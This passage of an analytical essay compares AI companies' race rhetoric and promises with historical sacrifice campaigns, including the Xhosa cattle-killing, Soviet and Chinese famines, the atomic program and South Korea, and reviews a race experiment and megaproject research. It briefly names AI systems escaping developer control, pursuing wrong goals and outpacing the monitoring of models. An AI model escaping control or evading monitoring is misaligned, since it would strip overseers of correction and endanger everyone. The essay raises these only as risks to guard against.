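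There is also considerable evidence on the other side. In 2017 the Chinese government adopted a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, declared superintelligence his goal. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are only months behind the leading American models. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

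These facts show that China wants to be strong in AI and has companies that can achieve it. Ó hÉigeartaigh claims only that the Chinese state is not trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate the world, and a perfect score in a mathematics contest doesn't contradict that. The most telling recent evidence is an essay that the Communist Party's theory journal published in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

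A government that fears superintelligence might want an agreement, or might decide to build it first. The essay is consistent with either. Public statements also can't rule out a secret program, so Rendall and colleagues qualify their conclusion with "yet" and "at any rate in public". American analysts in the 1950s had the same difficulty with Soviet missile bases.

For the companies' argument, though, China's intentions may matter less than either side supposes. If American labs paused, Chinese companies could overtake them by continuing their ordinary commercial work. How soon would depend on the size of the American lead and how much Chinese developers rely on American models. If the best Chinese models were six months behind and kept improving at their usual speed, they would catch up in six months. If half of that speed came from copying American models and was lost during the pause,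 catching up would take a year.

How much rivals copy American models is disputed, but American companies complain about it. Amodei has called for a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. If distillation is as important as he implies, a pause by the leaders would slow the followers too. We then couldn't assume that the least careful developers would set the pace, since they would depend partly on the leaders' work. Anthropic can hardly argue both that its rivals depend on copying American models and that they would advance just as fast without new ones to copy.

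Most of an American lab's nearest rivals are also American and subject to the same laws. Congress could slow Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI together, without a treaty or inspectors in China, for at least as long as the American lead lasts. That might be only a few months, but Bostrom thinks safety improves fastest in those months if they come at the right moment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar idea in 2024 to argue for racing. He wrote that America should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of it on safety when the dangerous period came. This is the most serious version of the race argument because it gives speed a purpose other than winning. But it works only if the leader uses its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.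 Anthropic's appendix does at least commit the company to using a clear lead this way.

They also object that Aschenbrenner assumes China would do nothing while America pulled ahead. A rival that expected to face a decisive disadvantage might attack, or might be ready to risk nuclear war, as the United States was over Cuba. A country can therefore lose the race, the race can start a war, or the winner can lose control of what it has built. People who say that a country can't risk pausing are usually thinking only of losing the race, and hurrying makes loss of control more likely.

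The third danger also gives rivals a reason to help each other, because no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment in the same way. These may be harder to share than the locks were, because techniques that make a model do what its developers want often make it a better product too, and companies guard such techniques.

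Even if the race is mostly a story now, it could become real. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to compete if Americans keep insisting that the race has begun. The people who said nobody else would stop would then appear to have been right all along.

### A race between strangers for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment to test whether competition makes people careless. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They matched the participants in pairs and asked each to play a company in a race for technological supremacy.

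In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points right away. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players 2 each. If one player chose each, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

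Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

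The next table shows how many points a player could expect from making the same choice for nine rounds. The figures are calculated from the experiment's payoffs and do not appear in the paper.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

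At a 10 per cent maximum, a player should choose Unsafe whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 or 90 per cent, the game resembles the assurance game that the labs describe. Each player does best by matching the rival's choice, but two Unsafe players end up far worse off than two Safe ones.

The trust is fragile, though. A player who cuts a corner once in nine rounds against an always-Safe rival wins the whole prize with only a 10 per cent risk, even when the maximum risk is set at 90 per cent. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing fair. Real companies may face a similar temptation, since skipping one round of testing is much easier to excuse than abandoning safety altogether.

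People chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Before collecting any data, the experimenters had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90 per cent than at 60. They had also expected a person's general taste for gambling to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction was borne out. The experimenters added the 10 per cent version later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted.

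The findings the study emphasizes come from unplanned analyses. The strongest is that players copied each other. A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next. When the analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from reckless players happening to be paired together.

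The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title. The idea that falling behind drives unsafe development is plausible, but these data support it only in part. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect reverses, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis, which assumes that being ahead has the same effect whatever the players had just chosen, also finds, if anything, slightly more Unsafe choices among those in the lead.

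The experiment cannot show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. To test that, the researchers would have needed some participants to develop the technology alone, with the same risks and rewards. They acknowledge that they kept the competition constant, and that the game was short and simple compared with a real race. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt people who never entered the race. The players were also strangers competing for £2, with no shareholders, regulators or reputation to consider.

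But unlike the AI companies, each player saw after every round exactly what the other had done, how far ahead each was and how much risk each had built up. Auditors and inspectors would try to give the companies, or the United States and China, the same sort of information. The players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They couldn't talk, make a binding promise or punish a cheat except by cheating back, so seeing what a rival is doing may not be enough without a way to enforce an agreement.

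## Warning signs from the historical cases, applied to AI

The AI companies' case shares more with the historical ones than fear of a rival. The table lists the answers to the opening section's four questions for each of the five cases.

| Case | What leaders promised, and by when | What they asked, and of whom | Why they said speed mattered | What they did when the promise slipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
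| Xhosa cattle-killing, 1856–57 | The dead and new herds would rise, first in mid-August 1856 | Everyone was to kill their cattle, destroy their grain and stop sowing | The dead would rise sooner, and a storm would sweep away those who refused | Set new dates and asked for more killing |
| Soviet Union, 1928–33 | An industrial power in five years, then four | Peasants were to give up their grain and farms | Foreign enemies would attack a backward country | Blamed managers and "wreckers" and kept collecting grain |
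| China, 1958–61 | More steel than Britain in fifteen years, then five; full communism soon after | Peasants were to hand over grain, smelt iron and dig reservoirs | China should overtake Britain, and reach communism before the Soviet Union | Purged the critic and pressed on until mass starvation |
| American atomic program, 1939–63 | Weapons that would end world wars; very cheap power within a generation | Islanders were to leave home; miners and downwinders bore radiation, mostly without being told | Germany, and later the Soviet Union, might get ahead | Went on after Germany dropped out, but ended open-air tests in 1963 |
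| South Korea, 1961–87 | 1,000 dollars a head by the early 1980s | Workers were to accept long hours, low pay and no free unions | North Korea might attack | Met the target early, cut back heavy industry in 1979–80, and kept the limits on unions until 1987 |

### New dates for the same demand

When a date passed, the Xhosa prophets named another and told people to kill more cattle. They could easily move the date because the next one was always close enough to justify another effort.

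AI company leaders have a mixed record of predicting dates. Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped by a year or two, as he had said it might, while Altman's forecast of novel insights from AI in 2026 came true.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the companies promise a future too vague to check. Ordinary hype fades within a few years, but he thinks this kind can hold investors' attention for much longer, and that its promoters use the bright future to justify present sacrifices. He also doubted that AGI was feasible, a doubt that has held up poorly. His point about vagueness still applies to AGI, which has no agreed definition, but much less to Amodei's promise about cancer, because cancer deaths in 2038 can be counted.

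A missed date is weak evidence by itself, because most large projects miss theirs. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Bent Flyvbjerg reports that nine in ten projects costing a billion dollars or more run over budget, about one in ten finishes on schedule, and about one in ten delivers the expected benefits. He multiplies the three chances to conclude that roughly one project in a thousand meets all its targets. This assumes the three are independent, but a late project is also likely to be an expensive one, so the true share should be higher.

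A later, larger database supports this. Flyvbjerg and Gardner, summarizing their book *How Big Things Get Done*, say that about 48 per cent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 per cent on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent on budget, on time and with the promised benefits. The share on budget is much higher than in the earlier paper, perhaps because the database covers more kinds of project.

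The errors also compound. For railways, Flyvbjerg found an average cost overrun of 44.7 per cent and an average passenger shortfall of 51.4 per cent. Suppose planners expect a line to cost 100 million dollars and bring 150 million in benefits. With average errors, and if benefits fall in line with passengers, it would cost about 145 million and bring about 73 million, losing about half the money spent instead of gaining 50 million.

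Flyvbjerg adds that sponsors tend to choose the projects that look best on paper, which are often the ones with the most optimistic forecasts. He calls this the "survival of the unfittest". Something similar could happen in AI without anyone lying. If investors and engineers prefer the company with the boldest promise and the nearest date, the promises the public hears most will be bolder than the average researcher's. But AI forecasts have also been too pessimistic, which is rare for railway forecasts. Many researchers in 2025 doubted that existing methods would get as far as they have.

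### Blame for the doubters

Xhosa believers blamed each failure on the neighbors who still had cattle, and Stalin blamed his on saboteurs. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, notes a milder version among people who promote new technologies. When a technology disappoints, they blame too little money, too many laws, or a society that wasn't ready.

Some of the language about AI is harsher than that. In a 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen dismissed critics as "Luddites" or "communists" (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*). The heads of the leading labs are usually more polite. If abundance fails to spread, they could blame governments for not sharing it. Nobody can tell yet whether they would, because none of their largest promises has failed so far.

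People who have given up a great deal for a promise may also cling to it without pressure from a leader. The best-known evidence is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, committed members believed more firmly and began seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. Someone who has lost a job over a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the prophecy was true after all.

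Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, examined the researchers' newly opened papers and concluded that the book's central claims are false. The group had been seeking converts for months before December through letters to editors, a planned book and talks to teenagers. It broke up afterwards, and in 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceship to pick her up.

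The researchers had also steered events. The group revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to come, he confessed to doubts, which prompted Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, to declare, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then announced that his faith had returned. Martin wrote the message for which the book is famous only after this announcement, claiming that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

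Other evidence supports this. Kelly lists studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions weakened recruitment or belief. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues) discusses the largest attempt by several laboratories to repeat a core dissonance experiment, in which researchers induce people to act against their own views, and that attempt also failed. Gulyas, a scholar quoted in The Debrief, thinks the book's flaws damage the theory less than Kelly claims, and notes that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prediction failed.

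The Xhosa and Soviet evidence doesn't depend on Festinger's study, but the criticism of that study changes how to read it. Martin's followers could go home when the saucers didn't come. A Xhosa family that had killed its herd couldn't get the animals back, and a Ukrainian peasant in 1933 couldn't leave the region. So people may keep following a failed promise mainly because they can't recover what they gave up, or because leaders can force them to continue. In AI, an engineer who stops believing in a predicted date can change jobs, but a company that has borrowed to build data centers has a much stronger reason to keep believing.

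### Decisions by people who don't pay

Bikini is the clearest case of one group deciding and another making the sacrifice. Officers in Washington chose the atoll, and 167 islanders lost it. But a promise can be unsound even when leaders share the sacrifice, as Sarhili did when he killed his own cattle.

Unlike the decision-makers at Bikini, AI companies' leaders would share the worst outcome, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them and their families. But they stand to gain far more than most people if things go well, so the same risk can be a better bet for them than for a retired teacher. They also suffer almost none of the smaller harms, such as data center noise or a new graduate's unanswered job applications.

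Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how the companies present their right to decide by comparing an essay by Altman with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He finds that each author denies being a prophet but then prophesies, treats AGI as the next step in history, admits some risks inside a hopeful story, and makes his company seem indispensable without mentioning that it sells anything. The people who would benefit most, such as the poor and the sick, appear in the essays but had no part in writing them. Barkett objects that, unlike governments, the companies have no formal democratic accountability for the futures they promote.

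Barkett analyzed only two essays, both from 2024, and he doesn't claim to know whether they persuaded anyone. He wrote that futures with a slower pace don't appear in them. By the summer of 2026, Amodei had signed a statement asking for the tools to slow AI down, so slowing down is now at least under discussion.

Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) recounts economists' suggestion that forecasters should have "skin in the game", with rewards for accurate estimates and penalties for bad ones, from lost bonuses to lawsuits. A chief executive who promises cures within ten years could, for example, take some of his pay in shares that he receives only if cancer deaths fall. This might make executives more careful about what they promise, but it would not address the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to enforce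 the penalty.

### Punished messengers and inflated figures

After Mao purged Peng Dehuai, frightened officials kept reporting harvests that didn't exist, and the state collected grain based on those reports.

The AI companies have not always tolerated criticism well. In May 2024, news came out that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, and the company released people from the agreements. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who argued for a healthy American lead in AI, says the company fired him partly for warning its board about weak security. OpenAI says his warnings were not the reason.

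There is more evidence on the other side, and none of it would have been possible in Henan in 1959. More than a thousand employees publicly asked for the means to slow down their industry. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote on the company's website that its main method of monitoring its models was becoming less reliable, and he kept his job. A 2025 California law protects employees of frontier companies who report serious dangers.

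Outsiders can also check many of the figures. Anyone can test a released model, and mathematicians can check a proof, much as foreign buyers tested South Korean goods. But only the companies can run their unreleased models, and they decide what to say about them. Impressive claims benefit their investors and strengthen their argument for racing.

### Targets that rise in mid-course

Both Mao and Stalin raised their industrial targets before anyone had met the earlier ones.

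The central claim of the sociologist Harro van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) is that "promises are converted into requirements". An engineer says that something may be possible. Funders put it into a program with milestones, and rivals hear about the program and start their own. From then on, a laboratory that skips the work is falling behind, and people treat work that used to be optional as a duty.

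Van Lente illustrates this with the worldwide race for high-definition television. Japan had a working system in the 1980s. European governments and manufacturers, afraid of losing the market, paid for a rival analog standard, then abandoned it in the early 1990s as digital television overtook it. In *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, Joly and Le Renard (2021) use nuclear energy, among other examples, to describe how such promises make a new technology look necessary.

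AI fits this pattern closely. In 2023, self-improving AI was mostly a subject of speculation, but by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was calling it the only way to stay at the frontier. The industry's goal has also moved from AGI to superintelligence.

But targets can rise for a good reason. South Korea set higher export goals as it met the earlier ones, and AI developers have mostly raised theirs after their models succeeded. Mao's forecast was alarming because it rose without evidence. The more worrying change in AI is that some safety commitments, such as Anthropic's promise to stop training, have weakened while capability goals have grown.

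### The race after the rival has gone

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had no bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.

AI companies still have real rivals, so this sign hasn't appeared in the same form, but the rivals they name have changed. Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared that Google would control the technology. OpenAI still competes with Google, but it now also competes with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, and the companies often cite China when they explain why America can't stop. If the companies keep racing whichever rival they name, that rival may not be their main reason for racing.

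An offer from China to negotiate limits that both sides could check would be a fair test. Some American companies have said they would slow down if others did. A company that found a new reason to hurry after such an offer would be in the position of the scientists who stayed at Los Alamos after the threat of a German bomb had passed.

### Spending what recovery would need

The three famines share a warning sign, the loss of stored food or of the means to grow more. The Xhosa destroyed their grain and left their fields bare, some Soviet peasants ate their seed, and Chinese families had to give up their own stores of food. After that, even a quick change of mind couldn't have fed everyone.

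The reserves at stake with AI are less obvious than food. One is the supply of experienced people. If companies stop hiring junior lawyers or programmers because AI does their work, there will be fewer senior ones in ten years to check what the AI produces, or to take over if it fails. So far, though, the measured drop in young people's employment is modest.

Another reserve is researchers' ability to read a model's reasoning before it acts. Researchers expect this ability to shrink. A third is the leading company's head start, a few months it could use for safety work. A company that speeds up whenever a rival gets close will have no head start left when it needs that time.

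### No rule for stopping

Neither the Xhosa prophets nor the scientists at Los Alamos had agreed in advance on what would make them stop. Flyvbjerg finds this in ordinary projects too, and quotes a description of megaprojects as "easy to begin and difficult and expensive to stop", because so many people commit money and reputations early. Some politicians count on this. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, advised in 2013, "Start digging a hole and make it so big, there's no alternative" to finding the money to fill it.

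Anthropic has withdrawn most of its rule for when to stop, and OpenAI has no clear one, yet both have paused some of their work. Pausing without a rule is much better than having a rule and ignoring it, but it means the next pause depends on who is in charge and how close the competition is at the time.

Investment makes it harder to stop. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research on government AI strategies that found a "lock-in" effect, in which "investments require returns, and promises demand fulfillment". A company that has sold shares to the public based on its growth has to explain every halt to its shareholders.

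### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James C. Scott asked why so many well-meant plans to improve people's lives ended in catastrophe. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State*, discusses Soviet collectivization and compulsory villages in Tanzania at length and counts the Great Leap Forward among the same disasters. He argues that the worst cases of social engineering by a state need four things together:

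- **Administrative ordering.** Officials simplify society until they can count and control it. Scott compares this to the modern beehive, whose neat frames let a keeper see how much honey there is and take just enough for the bees to survive the winter. Collective farms made grain just as easy to find and remove, but officials didn't leave enough for the winter.
- **High-modernist ideology.** Leaders have great confidence that science and technology can redesign society. Scott treats this as a faith that borrows the prestige of science without its doubts.
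- **An authoritarian state.** The government is willing and able to impose the design by force. War, revolution and economic collapse make such governments more likely, because emergencies help leaders seize emergency powers.
- **A prostrate civil society.** Unions, churches, newspapers and local groups are too weak to resist.

Scott says that a grand vision isn't dangerous on its own. In parliamentary countries, where planners have to negotiate with organized citizens, it can lead to useful reform. He attributes the failures to what the plans left out, chiefly the practical knowledge of the people who had to carry them out. For example, workers can nearly halt a factory by following its rules to the letter, because production relies on habits that no rulebook contains. Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) draws the moderate conclusion that the people a policy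 affects should help design it.

The Soviet and Chinese famines fit all four conditions. The Xhosa case doesn't, but no state planned it, so it lies outside Scott's subject. South Korea had confident planners, an authoritarian government and controlled unions, and the plan mostly worked. This is compatible with Scott, who says the four conditions are necessary for a full disaster but not that they always produce one. The American case is harder to reconcile with Scott, because the United States was a democracy with a free press, yet it exposed miners and families to radiation. Most of those people didn't know about the danger, and the Marshall Islanders had a military governor, so secrecy and distance had much of the effect on them that a dictatorship would have had.

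The AI companies strongly meet Scott's second condition. Some people would say they are starting to meet the first, as AI systems learn to record and predict what people do. But the companies lack a state's power to compel, and civil society is resisting them. Town councils reject data centers, newspapers attack the chief executives, and Florida has gone to court. Scott thinks large-scale capitalism can also flatten local differences, but only where that makes money. On his account, an AI version of the Great Leap Forward is unlikely unless governments take over the effort and use the race to justify emergency powers, as Park used the threat from North Korea.

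That reassurance applies only to disasters like collectivization, which needed years of obedience from millions of officials and peasants. An AI system that escaped its developers' control wouldn't need anyone's obedience, and a lively civil society might not have time to react.

### Where the comparison is too harsh, and where it is too mild

Scott's conditions explain much of why it is unfair to compare AI companies with Stalin. Their employees can resign and speak, and some have done both, while a Chinese peasant in 1959 could do neither. Newspapers in the countries where the leading labs work can report what goes wrong, whereas Soviet papers didn't report the famine. Investors choose their risk. The companies have delayed models and paused training, though this set them back somewhat. They have also delivered part of what was promised, including results in mathematics, cheaper AI and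 better hurricane forecasts, while the new cattle the Xhosa prophets promised never appeared.

In the famines, people suffered because the promised plenty didn't come. With AI, the danger grows as the technology succeeds, because a system that can do a century of biology in a decade can also do more harm if it pursues the wrong goal or serves the wrong person. So evidence that the companies can build what they promise is also evidence that the risks they describe are real.

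The AI case is worse than the historical ones partly because it involves more people without asking them. The Soviet government ruled about 160 million people, and the people of Bikini Atoll at least heard the governor's request to leave. An AI catastrophe could reach everyone, including people in countries that have no AI industry and no say in American law.

The other is that an extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake. In every historical case, the survivors eventually changed course. China's famine, for example, eased quickly once Mao's government reversed its policies. This came too late for the people who had died, but the country recovered.

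Some optimism about AI depends on this kind of recovery. Altman, for example, expects society to learn to cope with hacks and scams. The economist Albert Hirschman made a general case for that attitude in 1967, arguing that people underestimate both the difficulty of big projects and their own ability to solve problems, so ignorance gets useful projects started. He called this the Hiding Hand. Flyvbjerg replies that in too many projects the creativity needed to rescue them never comes. Altman may well be right about scams and software flaws, since people have decades of practice repairing such damage. But people might get no second attempt after losing control of superintelligence, a risk Altman himself puts in a separate class.

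### Successes that nobody calls sacrifices

The five cases are not a random sample, and historians are drawn to disasters. When sacrifices bring the promised abundance, people tend to call the hardship an investment and forget it.

For example, suppose 100 governments ask their people for a hard few years, and 90 of the efforts succeed. If historians write a book about each of the 10 disasters but about only 9 of the successes, a reader who judges by those books will conclude that such promises fail more than half the time, when the true figure is one in ten.

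Selection can also favor cases that turned out well. Hirschman studied only 11 projects, and he told a colleague that he had deliberately slanted his analysis "to emphasize unexpected successes". Kelly argues that research on failed prophecies has a similar bias. Scholars had concluded that religious groups usually survive them, but groups that have dissolved are much harder to find and study than groups that still exist. Two of the five groups that one influential review counted as survivors had in fact fallen apart immediately.

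The usefulness of a warning sign depends on how often it also appears in successes. Suppose again that one drive in ten ends in disaster, and that 90 per cent of the disasters show a certain sign. If 60 per cent of the successes show it, seeing the sign raises the chance of disaster only from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. If 10 per cent of the successes show it, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

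Nobody has those percentages for promises of abundance, but South Korea, the one success among the five cases, offers a rough check. It had a powerful rival, rising targets, workers making sacrifices that others had decided on, and no rule for when the restrictions would end, so those signs can't be enough to predict a catastrophe. But Park's officials could bring him bad news and keep their jobs, and farmers kept their land and their food. Officials and farmers had neither protection in the Soviet and Chinese famines, and the Xhosa who doubted the prophecy faced raids while the grain pits emptied. The treatment of bad news and the loss of reserves therefore look like the more informative signs, although a single success is weak evidence for ranking them.

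A better test would copy Flyvbjerg's method. Researchers would list every large national drive of one kind, such as crash industrialization programs since 1900, before looking at the outcomes. They would then record what each government promised, whom it asked to make sacrifices, and which of the warning signs appeared. The list would have to include unremarkable successes and programs that governments quietly dropped after a year.
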